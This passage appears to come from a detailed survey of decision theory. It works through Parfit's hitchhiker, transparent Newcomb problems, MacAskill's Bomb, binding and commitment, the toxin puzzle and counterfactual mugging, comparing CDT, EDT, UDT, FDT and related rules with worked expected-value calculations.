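If s is 0.9 and d is 0.99, r is 0.892. If s is 0.5, r is 0.5 even with a perfect lie detector, and the traveller's policy makes no difference to his chances. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that their agents are smart enough to know what they would do in town. In Arbital's version, the driver also asks whether the traveller has really thought it through, and watches his face as he answers.

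### How accurate the driver has to be

Let V be the value of rescue and c the payment, and count death as zero. The driver rescues people whose policy is to pay with probability q1, and people whose policy is to refuse with probability q2. Payers average q1 × (V − c) and refusers average q2 × V, so paying is the better policy when

q1(V − c) > q2V

If the driver is equally accurate about both, q1 is r and q2 is 1 − r. The condition becomes

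r > V/(2V − c)

With V at $1,000,000 and c at $1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025.

| Accuracy (r) | Average for payers | Average for refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.51 | $509,490 | $490,000 |
| 0.6 | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 0.9 | $899,100 | $100,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10,000 |

In the ordinary Newcomb problem the threshold is 0.5005, twice as far above one half as the traveller's. This is because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 whether or not the million is in the other box, while the traveller pays only if the driver rescues him, which happens about half the time near the threshold.

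By the same condition, the highest price worth agreeing to is V × (2r − 1)/r. If the driver is 60 per cent accurate, the traveller should be willing to pay up to a third of what his life is worth to him, or about $333,000. At 99 per cent he should be willing to pay nearly $990,000.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a driver who is easier to fool and rescues 30 per cent of the people who would refuse to pay. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, refusing has an expected value of −$700,000. Paying the usual $1,000 is the better policy if she rescues more than about 30.03 per cent of those who would pay. According to Arbital, a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is also enough to make paying the better policy, if the traveller values the change in his chance of survival at more than $1,000.

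### Deciding in town

Once the traveller is in town, CDT assigns V − c to paying and V to refusing, because nothing he does now can affect the rescue. EDT assigns the same values, because he can see that he is in town, so the probability that the driver rescued him is 1 whether or not he pays. The driver's accuracy appears in neither calculation. Both theories therefore recommend refusing, although EDT recommends one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

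A follower of either theory would therefore refuse to pay, and he knows this while he is still in the desert. The driver correctly predicts the refusal ninety-nine times out of a hundred and leaves him there.

In *updateless choice*, a UDT agent carries out whichever policy looked best before he observed anything. Before the driver judges him, a policy of paying in town is worth $989,010 and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000. When he reaches town, he learns which part of his policy to carry out, but he doesn't recalculate the policy's value, so he pays.

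An FDT agent also pays, but his reasoning is slightly different. His observations determine which output of his decision function he considers varying. In town, he asks what would follow if the function gave a different output for the input "I am in town". If the output were "refuse", he would have foreseen this in the desert, his face would have shown it, and the driver would probably have left him. The two outputs therefore have the same values as the UDT agent's two policies. According to Arbital, a TDT agent pays as well, even though he revises his probabilities on arrival. When he supposes that his algorithm outputs "refuse", he supposes that he died in the desert.

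The two sides disagree about which travellers to compare. Suppose 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse all meet a driver who is 99 per cent accurate. She brings 990 of the payers to town and only ten of the refusers. Those ten refusers are each $1,000 better off than the payers in town, but the other 990 refusers died in the desert, compared with ten payers. A CDT or EDT agent in town compares only the people there, because he is no longer at risk of dying in the desert.

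### Two transparent boxes

In Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes. Unlike Parfit's hitchhiker, it involves no desert or promise. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent then sees two full boxes.

CDT and EDT value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000, so they recommend taking both. FDT recommends taking one. To evaluate taking both, an FDT agent supposes that her decision function outputs "both boxes" for the input "two full boxes". The predictor would then probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty. If so, she would not see two full boxes, and the function's output for a different input would determine what she did.

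To calculate the threshold, assume that an agent who finds the second box empty always takes the $1,000. If her policy is to take one box when both are full, she averages r × M + (1 − r) × K. If her policy is to take both, she averages (1 − r) × M + K. Taking one is the better policy when

r(M − K) > (1 − r)M

This is the hitchhiker's condition with M in place of V and K in place of c, so the threshold is again 0.50025. At 99 per cent accuracy, the averages are $990,010 and $11,000. Each is $1,000 more than the hitchhiker's corresponding average, because the person who finds an empty box still leaves with $1,000.

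Yet many people think the traveller should pay and also think the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two explanations. One is that Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money left behind in the box, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert. The other is that the hitchhiker story has a moral side, since a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who has just saved his life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

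The moral explanation seems more important than a difference in presentation. A person who wants to keep promises or repay kindness has a reason to pay under both CDT and EDT, because that desire changes how much he values each outcome. His intuition about the traveller may be sound for people like him but give no evidence about the selfish traveller in the problem. The stories also start at different points. The hitchhiker's begins in the desert, when his policy can still save him, while the other is easily read as starting with the money in view.

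Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's recommendation to leave the visible $1,000 "insane". He also objects to describing the recommendation as a judgement about what would happen if the agent took both boxes. She can see the million, so in ordinary English she would get $1,001,000. He thinks FDT's defenders should say instead that they evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. Put that way, the evaluation looks stranger, because when an FDT agent sees two full boxes and considers taking both, 99 per cent of the weight in her calculation falls on cases where the second box is empty and she never has this choice.

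Yudkowsky and Soares reply by pointing to outcomes and by making an argument about information. An EDT agent pays not to look inside Newcomb's opaque box, and one who expected to face the transparent boxes would likewise pay for a blindfold. It would be worth up to $979,000 to her if the predictor had foreseen it. An FDT agent wouldn't need a blindfold, because she acts the same way when she can see. This is a real objection to EDT for anyone who thinks that more information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. But it doesn't show that a person who has already seen the money should leave any of it.

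### Forecasts that the agent can make true or false

Drescher's predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. Schwarz says only that a demon fills the second box if she has predicted that the participant will one-box. But the participant's choice can depend on whether she sees that box full or empty, which the demon determines, so there are four policies to consider.

| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
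|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | One-boxing only |
| Take both | Take both | Two-boxing only |
| Take one box | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take one box | Neither |

If a participant takes only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, the demon's prediction comes true whether she fills the box or leaves it empty. Even perfect accuracy therefore no longer determines the participant's chance of getting $1 million. If she fills the box half the time for people with this policy, they average $500,500.

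Someone who takes one box whatever she sees does much better with a demon who is right 99 per cent of the time. Only a forecast of one-boxing can be right about her, so the demon fills the box 99 per cent of the time and she averages $990,000. An updateless agent should therefore be prepared to leave the $1,000 even when she can see that the other box is empty, unless the demon fills the box about 99 per cent of the time for people who make every forecast come true by taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty.

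If a participant takes both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty, nobody can predict her choice accurately and also let her see whether that box is full. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an essay from August 2025, points out that the usual transparent problem avoids this difficulty, because a forecast about what she would do on seeing a full box can be correct even if the box she sees is empty.

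### The bomb in the left-hand box

The hitchhiker and the agent with two full boxes have both seen good news. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes *Bomb*, a problem in which the agent sees bad news. She must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it.

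A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast her choice. It put the bomb in Left if it forecast that she would take Right, and left the box empty if it forecast Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. According to a note, it forecast Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so her choice cannot affect her reputation or any future forecast.

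CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the bomb. If the agent's decision function had output "Left", the simulation would have done the same, the predictor would not have put a bomb in the box, and she would have saved $100.

Let e be the predictor's error rate and D the disvalue of burning to death, in dollars. A policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb costs D with probability e and otherwise costs nothing. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy when

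e × D < $100

At MacAskill's error rate, this is true for any D below $10²⁶. For someone who puts D at $10 million, the risk costs far less than a trillionth of a cent. But if the predictor errs more than once in 100,000 cases, the same person should have a policy of taking Right. Anyone who thinks that no amount of money could compensate for even the smallest chance of such a death should have that policy at any error rate above zero.

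One commenter on MacAskill's essay objected that people judge tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly. Most would refuse $100 to press a button with a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, even with no predictor involved. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left would then be the better policy if the predictor erred less than about one time in ten. This makes the example less frightening, but an FDT agent would still choose a certain loss of $1,000 over a certain loss of $100.

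### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most utility. Expected utility theory is a way of handling uncertainty, and he thinks nobody should need it when there is none. An FDT agent could object that she is never completely certain of anything, even that she is looking at a bomb. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

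Several commenters replied that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The traveller in town knows exactly what each act would bring, and paying leaves him $1,000 poorer. So anyone who accepts the principle has to say that the traveller should refuse to pay, and that the agent with two full boxes should take both.

This reply works only against people who think it is rational to pay, and MacAskill doesn't. He allows that it may be best to be the sort of person who pays, but denies that this makes paying the right act. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, by another critic of the theory, argues that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average, but that which choice is rational is a separate question from what kind of agent to be.

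The cases also differ in a way that might justify paying the driver but not taking the bomb. The traveller's policy has saved his life, and he is handing over a small part of what he gained from it. The agent in *Bomb* has gained nothing from a policy of taking Left, which would have saved her $100 in nearly every case but kills her in this one. Someone could hold that people should pay for benefits they have actually received, and also that the agent in *Bomb* should take the right-hand box. UDT and FDT don't make this distinction, because they count a policy's benefits whether or not the agent receives them.

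### Judging the choice by the prior

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski defends taking the bomb by arguing that the agent should maximise expected utility under the *prior* of the decision problem, meaning the probabilities that applied before the predictor did anything. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who takes Left will do better than an agent who takes Right. He compares complaints about the bomb to a gambler's complaint, after losing a bet at those odds, that the bet no longer looks so rational.

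MacAskill thinks this standard gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By his prior he should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that the prior is for judging policies rather than individual choices, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better by the prior than "choose avocado whatever I learn". Using what he has learned is the best policy here because the sandwiches on offer don't depend on a prediction of what he would choose after tasting them.

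That answers the sandwich example. It also shows that predictor problems are special because what the agent would do after an observation affects how likely she is to make it. In Demski's game-theoretic terms, updateless choice requires only that a strategy be the best for the game as a whole. CDT requires it to be *subgame-optimal*, meaning it must also be best from each point the player could reach, including points that a good strategy makes very unlikely.

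But a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in *Bomb* can still save her life for $100. The commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared criticism of the FDT agent to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Unlike those passengers, who didn't know about the crash when they boarded, the agent knows about the bomb when she reaches for it.

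The same commenter conceded that considering everything, rather than only what is downstream of a choice, needs a justification, and that the case for it hadn't been as compelling as he would like. He also said that an FDT agent should expect to do well from the "natural" starting point of a problem, though not from every one. The natural starting point for the hitchhiker is the desert. In *Bomb* it is less obvious, because the story begins with the bomb already in the box.

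Demski answers that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a procedure that would reliably put agents into it. The procedure supplies the prior. For *Bomb*, the procedure would be to run the predictor on many agents and let each choose. If the predictor were perfect, this procedure could never present the bomb to an agent whose policy was to take Left, so MacAskill needs the error rate to put an FDT agent in this position. A critic can accept this as an account of how often agents face the bomb and still deny that it determines what an agent facing the bomb should do.

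### What the predictor foresaw

To apply FDT in *Bomb*, the agent has to know what the simulated agent saw, and one commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that he doesn't specify this. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box, the predictor forecast what she would do when no bomb was visible. UDT then recommends that she plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. It recommends taking the bomb only if the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing one.

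*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online essay from July 2026, finds a related problem with the note. To include the note in the simulation, the predictor would have to write it first. But whether there is a bomb depends on the simulation's result, so a note written in advance couldn't give the agent any information about the bomb. According to the essay, the predictor must therefore be asking a hypothetical question, namely what the agent would do if she saw a note reporting a bomb. The predictor leaves both the note and the bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left.

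*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, also from July 2026, repairs the story along these lines. The predictor now forecasts what the agent would do in exactly this situation, on seeing a bomb in Left, and if she takes Right she has to spend a few hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. FDT then clearly recommends taking Left despite the bomb, for anyone who would accept a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. MacAskill's argument can therefore survive the ambiguity in his original example.

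*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues instead that the agent doesn't know she will burn. Since the predictor simulated her, she may be the simulation, in which case taking Left only causes the predictor to leave the box empty. A commenter replied that if the predictor analysed her brain without simulating her, she would have no reason to think she was a simulation, but FDT would still recommend Left. Another commenter agreed that FDT's reasoning doesn't depend on her possibly being a simulation.

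Doubt about the rest of the story matters more. Suppose the agent thinks the bomb might be there whatever her policy was, perhaps because the predictor is a fraud. If she puts D at $10 million, a one-in-100,000 chance of this is enough to make Right the better policy, even when policies are judged by the prior. Hardly anyone could be more confident than that about a dead stranger's methods, so a real person who followed FDT would almost certainly pay the $100. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubt, but his objection then applies to an agent whose beliefs no real person could reasonably hold.

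*Pragmatic FDT* doesn't try to show that taking the bomb is the rational act. It accepts the explosion as a consequence of a policy that wins nearly everywhere else, and compares this to a company that refuses to pay ransoms and occasionally loses its data. On this view, critics are judging the branch where the bomb explodes while defenders are judging the whole policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right.

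*Reframing* describes taking the bomb as loyalty to the agent's past self, who would have committed to it if she had thought about the case in advance. Two commenters on MacAskill's essay had discussed what happens if she never made that commitment. One argued that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left before she opened her eyes. The other, who was defending UDT, agreed, but he wasn't sure how to answer an agent who said that she had made no such commitment, that she cared about the person now standing in front of the bomb, and that it was therefore rational for her to take Right.

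## Promises, dispositions and agents who change themselves

A CDT agent can avoid many of her losses to predictors by committing herself before the predictor examines her, because her commitment is then one of the causes of the forecast.

### What a CDT agent would pay for a commitment

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is 99 per cent accurate and will examine the agent tomorrow. If she does nothing today, she will two-box and can expect $11,000, but if she binds herself to one-box, she can expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a device that forced her to one-box. After the examination, she would want at least $1,000 to accept it, because it would then cost her the money in the transparent box and change nothing else.

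In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent would never pay to be bound not to smoke, however early she got the offer. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Simon Burgess with an early version of this comparison with Newcomb's problem. It shows that, even under CDT, the two problems are alike only after the predictor has finished examining the agent.

EDT agents sometimes have reason to bind themselves too. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a problem called *Newcomb's Soda*. An experimenter gives the agent one of two sodas at random. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns her $1,000,000 after the study. The other causes a desire for vanilla and earns her nothing. She then chooses one of the two ice creams, and gets $1,000 if she eats vanilla. Of the people who chose each flavour in the past, 90 per cent had drunk the soda that causes a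 desire for it.

When an EDT agent sees the ice creams, she values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before she drinks anything, however, she values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and a commitment to chocolate at $500,000, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. At that point, she would pay up to $1,000 to stop herself from choosing chocolate later.

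Yudkowsky thinks both agents are paying for something they could have had for free. People who one-box do equally well whether they decided yesterday or a moment ago, and the same is true of people who eat vanilla. A causal decision theorist can reply that only the early commitment *causes* the million to be there. Yudkowsky answers that an EDT agent could make a similar excuse, that choosing vanilla is worse news after drinking the soda than before. He concedes that his argument assumes only outcomes matter when comparing early and late decisions, which a causal decision theorist denies.

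### Rewriting at noon

Some agents might be able to change their whole way of deciding, instead of committing to one act. Yudkowsky's example is an AI system that can edit its own source code. Such a change is itself an act, so a CDT agent judges it by its effects. The change can influence a predictor who examines the agent afterwards, but not one who has already examined the agent.

Suppose the agent can change herself at noon. One predictor examined her in the morning and another will examine her in the afternoon. That evening she will face a separate pair of boxes from each predictor, with the usual sums. Each predictor is 99 per cent accurate about what she will do. Let p be her confidence at noon that the morning predictor has put a million in its opaque box.

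| What she does in the evening | Value at noon under CDT | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes from each predictor | p × $1,000,000 + $12,000 | $22,000 |
| Takes one box from each | p × $1,000,000 + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Takes both from the morning predictor and one from the afternoon predictor | p × $1,000,000 + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes one from the morning predictor and both from the afternoon predictor | p × $1,000,000 + $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

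Whatever p is, the third option has the highest value at noon, so she turns herself into an agent who one-boxes against predictors who examine her after noon and two-boxes against those who examined her before noon. The morning predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so on average she wins $979,000 less than an agent who one-boxes against both predictors. If both forecasts depend on her decision function, FDT recommends one-boxing against both.

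Her choice depends on when the predictor gathers its information. If the morning predictor waited until midnight to fill the boxes but never looked at her again, she would still two-box. When she first hears about the boxes does not matter either, provided that her new way of deciding covers such cases. She therefore has reason to rewrite herself as soon as she can, because she will later two-box against any predictor who examines her before the rewrite.

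*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent who can bind herself at any point in her life can't influence that forecast, so she two-boxes and usually gets only $1,000.

An agent should also consider which predictors she is likely to meet. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a problem called *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but people committed to one-boxing in the original get $1,000, while two-boxers get $1,001,000. If the predictors in both problems are perfect, a disposition to one-box in the original problem gains $999,000 there and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. It is worth acquiring only if the original problem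 is at least slightly more likely to come up than the revenge problem.

Schwarz sees no reason to think so. A commenter replied that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and one another, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems.

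### Whether the inability to bind excuses CDT

Causal decision theorists could say that a CDT agent does badly because she cannot bind herself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made this kind of defence in 2004, using a story without a predictor. Within two minutes, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. They concluded that Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, and that the story doesn't reveal a fault in her reasoning.

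Meacham rejects this defence because an agent who can bind herself has more options, and so faces a different decision problem. A theory that gives bad advice in one problem isn't excused because it would have given good advice in another. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) compares binding to charm. A traveller who could charm any driver into rescuing him would also escape the desert, but nobody would conclude that Parfit's driver punishes people for lacking charm. She leaves people behind because she expects them not to pay.

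These objections seem right about what the defence can establish, but they don't show that CDT's advice is bad. A causal decision theorist can still say that two-boxing is the best act available to someone who can't bind herself.

The word "binding" also covers two abilities that Meacham separates. An agent might have an extra option that takes her straight to the result of a plan, or the willpower to carry out any plan she makes. Willpower doesn't help someone who always follows CDT, because following the plan would sometimes require an act that CDT rejects. Schwarz says a person who has bound herself to one-box no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes and carries out her plan like an automaton. On his view, a rational agent can end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally *decide* to one-box.

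### From a rational disposition to a rational act

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that keeping such a commitment can be a rational decision. One of his examples, adapted from David Hume, concerns two selfish farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him only if she expects him to return the help, but once his own harvest is in, helping her is just a cost to him. Gauthier assumes that each farmer can tell what the other is disposed to do. Applied to this case, the argument in his *Morals by Agreement* (1986) runs as follows:

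1. It is rational for the farmer to be disposed to return help, because he will do better with this disposition than without it.
2. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational for him to return the help, even after his own harvest is in.

Greene's account of prediction raises a problem for premise 1. Dispositions can change, and the neighbour wants to know what the farmer will do after the harvest, not what he is disposed to do now. If she could see only his present disposition, he would do best to have it now and lose it once she had helped him. Premise 1 therefore holds only if he can't easily discard the disposition or she can predict his later act.

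Parfit replied by disputing premise 2. He argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, an armed robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless he opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that what he does under its influence is rational.

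Gauthier could say that the drug prevents Parfit from choosing at all, so his behaviour isn't a test of what it is rational to choose. But in one of Yudkowsky's examples, the agent changes herself and still makes a choice. A superintelligence offers a mother $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill her daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order. It can monitor her thoughts, so taking box A in order to save her daughter won't work. If she can rewrite herself to choose alphabetically, she should, but Yudkowsky denies that this makes alphabetical order a more rational way to choose than maximising expected utility.

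A defender of Gauthier can point out that the farmer's neighbour cares only whether he will help, while the superintelligence cares how an agent decides. The two cases therefore differ, but premise 2 still needs an argument. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines attempts to provide one by evaluating ways of deliberating instead of individual acts. On this view, if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational to act as it directs, even against one's present preferences. Parfit's reply depends on evaluating the act separately from the way of deliberating, so that a good way of deliberating can sometimes lead to a bad act.

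### Which earlier time should count

Premise 2 also leaves open when the disposition has to be rational. Greene restates Gauthier's proposal in terms of plans: if following a plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should carry it out now. Before the driver judges the hitchhiker, the best plan is to pay, but a minute later it is to refuse, so the proposal needs to specify which time counts.

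Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* uses the time when the agent actually made a resolution. This works for a traveller who thinks ahead. But someone who learns about the prediction only after it was made had no chance to make a resolution, so the theory gives her the same advice as CDT.

Greene's second example shows that a plan isn't acceptable merely because it was best at some earlier time. An agent will have the chance to take $1,000. Long beforehand, a generous psychologist gives her $1,000,000,000 if he predicts that she will take it. Later, another psychologist gives her $1,000,000 if he predicts that she will refuse it. Both are 90 per cent accurate. Before either prediction, a plan to take the $1,000 has an expected value of $900,101,000, compared with $100,900,000 for a plan to refuse it. Between the two predictions, her plan can no longer affect whether she gets the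 billion, so refusing is the better plan.

In this case, being able to rewrite herself can make a CDT agent worse off. If she can never do so, she takes the $1,000 and averages $900,101,000. If she can do so only between the two predictions, she turns herself into someone who refuses the $1,000. The generous psychologist will probably have foreseen this, so her average falls by nearly $800 million.

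Greene's solution is *inceptive maximisation*, the rule that an agent should carry out the plan that would have been best "at the beginning". He considers using the beginning of her life, but prefers the beginning of everything, because it seems arbitrary to treat a prediction made just before her birth differently from one made just after it. She doesn't need to have made the plan, and she can use what she has since learned about a predictor's accuracy. Like CDT, the rule recommends smoking in the lesion problem, because no plan she could have made would have prevented the lesion. But it departs from CDT by recommending one-boxing against every predictor who is accurate enough, since all their predictions are made after the beginning.

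### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's rule replaces the earlier time with an earlier set of beliefs. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a decision problem includes her beliefs and desires at the time. The value of a strategy CS is

Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w is a possible world, iu(w) is its utility by her initial desires, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability she gives to w on the supposition that she follows CS. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. Meacham calls this *cohesive decision theory*. It recommends the acts she would have bound herself to, even if she never could have done so or never thought of it. She can still respond to what she has learned, because the strategy can assign different acts to different beliefs.

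Meacham constructed cohesive decision theory, without endorsing it, as a counterexample to the claim that agents who can't bind themselves meet disaster under every theory, which someone might use to excuse CDT. Under Meacham's rule, Eve can stop eating, for example. But Meacham admits that the rule also has odd consequences. Under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys even if she expects to give in and drink there, because going and not drinking is the best strategy.

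Yudkowsky and Soares name Meacham and Gauthier among the writers with ideas similar to FDT. Like Meacham's rule, FDT lets an agent act on the best policy without having committed to it beforehand. When she compares her options, an FDT agent supposes that her decision function has a different output, while Meacham's agent supposes, either causally or evidentially, that she follows a different strategy. The table compares these versions in two cases. In the first, a predictor modelled the agent's decision function before she was born. In the second, the lesion affects which strategies people follow, and she can't tell from her initial beliefs whether she has it.

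| | Forecast made before birth | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive, causal version | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Cohesive, evidential version | One box | Refrain |
| FDT | One box | Smoke |

Meacham's rule also depends on what counts as an agent's initial beliefs. Her first beliefs as an infant seem an arbitrary choice, so he prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. Greene objects that someone with no evidence wouldn't know what day it was. She might already be past the prediction, when it is too late for a plan to influence it. If the driver predicts almost perfectly and there is an even chance that the driver has already judged the traveller, the traveller should refuse to pay more than $500,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000. This is a serious problem for the causal version of the rule. The evidential version seems to avoid it, because the traveller's strategy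 is evidence of the driver's judgement whether that judgement is made tomorrow or was made yesterday.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is structured like the hitchhiker, but the payment depends on an intention. A billionaire offers the agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would be paid before the time comes to drink, and she is free to change her mind. Drinking can't help her by then, so Kavka concluded that a rational person would know she wasn't going to drink and therefore couldn't intend to.

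Greene compares this with a version in which the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that she will drink. The table applies if he never makes a mistake in either version.

| At midnight | In the afternoon | He detects intentions | He predicts acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink | She drinks | $1,000,000 and illness | $1,000,000 and illness |
| She intends to drink | She changes her mind | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
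| She doesn't intend to drink | She drinks anyway | Illness | $1,000,000 and illness |
| She doesn't intend to drink | She doesn't drink | Nothing | Nothing |

If the billionaire detects intentions, as in Kavka's version, the agent does best by intending to drink and then changing her mind. CDT recommends both steps, if she can manage them. Greene concludes that Kavka's puzzle poses no special problem for CDT agents, who are as likely as anyone else to get the money. If the billionaire instead predicts acts, the agent gets the money only if she will drink, so a CDT agent, who won't, doesn't get it. A device that forced her to drink would guarantee the money in the prediction version but not in Kavka's, because, as McClennen pointed out, it wouldn't ensure that she intended to drink.

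Greene thinks writers on the hitchhiker and similar cases often confuse the two kinds of billionaire. The philosopher John Broome, for instance, describes a wolf that will let a flock pass unharmed if the shepherd intends to hand over his juiciest lamb afterwards. But the wolf wants the lamb, so it cares about the shepherd's intention only as a sign of what he will do. Parfit's driver likewise cares about the hitchhiker's intention only as a sign of whether he will pay.

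Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, stresses that in both the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, an agent can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Greene is right that the two billionaires pay for different things, but how much this helps a CDT agent depends on whether she can form an intention she expects to abandon. If Kavka is right that she can't, the second row of the table is unavailable to her. She could intend to drink only if she expected to, and a CDT agent who knows how she will reason in the afternoon doesn't expect to, so she gets nothing from either billionaire.

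## Predictors that may lie, and predictors that make threats

Both of Greene's billionaires keep their word, as does nearly every predictor discussed so far. But an accurate predictor can also lie. A swindler might know exactly who will take one box and still leave every opaque box empty.

### How honest the predictor has to be

Let h be the probability that Newcomb's predictor follows its announced rule. If it doesn't, suppose it fills the opaque box with some probability b that has nothing to do with the agent's policy. One-boxers then find the million with probability h × q1 + (1 − h) × b, and two-boxers with probability h × q2 + (1 − h) × b. The terms containing b cancel, so one-boxers do better on average when

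h(q1 − q2) × M > K

With the usual payoffs and an accuracy of 0.99, EDT recommends one-boxing if h, the probability that the predictor is honest, exceeds 0.001/0.98, or about 0.001. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the predictor is honest, and that a dishonest one would fill half the boxes at random. One-boxing then has an expected value of $504,900 and two-boxing $496,100, so EDT recommends one-boxing even though she is nearly sure that the predictor is lying. FDT does too if an honest predictor's forecast would depend on her decision function. If she is also unsure of that dependence, and the two doubts are unrelated, she multiplies the probability of honesty by the probability of dependence. CDT recommends two-boxing whatever h is.

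A dishonest predictor might also reverse the rule and reward two-boxers. If it does so with probability g, then h − g replaces h in the condition. An agent who thinks the reversed rule is as likely as the announced one should take both boxes. Likewise, a participant who realized that Shafir and Tversky's program was fictitious had no reason to give up the 20 points.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a predictor that has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the predictor now asks her for $100. She had never heard of the arrangement, she will never meet the predictor again, and paying will bring her nothing. Nesov stipulates that the predictor is completely honest.

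Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 if the predictor never errs, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. More generally, let q1 and q2 be the chances that it predicts payment from people who would pay and from people who would refuse. If it breaks its rule, suppose that it still asks for the $100 only on tails, and that any payment on heads is unrelated to her policy. Paying is then the better policy when

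0.5 × h(q1 − q2) × $10,000 > 0.5 × $100

which simplifies to h(q1 − q2) > 0.01. An honest predictor needs an accuracy of only 0.505. One that is 99 per cent accurate needs to be honest with a probability of just over 0.01.

CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. UDT recommends paying, as does FDT if the agent evaluates her output without first ruling out heads. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as undefined. Once a TDT agent has ruled out heads, no output of her algorithm would bring her the $10,000.

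Nesov admits that paying seems absurd from the agent's position. He also stipulates that the coin would land tails in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so she can't reason that another version of her has the money. Someone who pays Parfit's driver in return for a benefit already received could consistently refuse to pay here, since the agent has received nothing.

A commenter on Nesov's essay defended paying by imagining the other outcome, in which the predictor tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you and you refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Another commenter objected that the agent isn't in that situation, because the coin has already landed. The wish shows that the disposition to pay is valuable. Parfit would accept this without agreeing that it is rational to act on the disposition.

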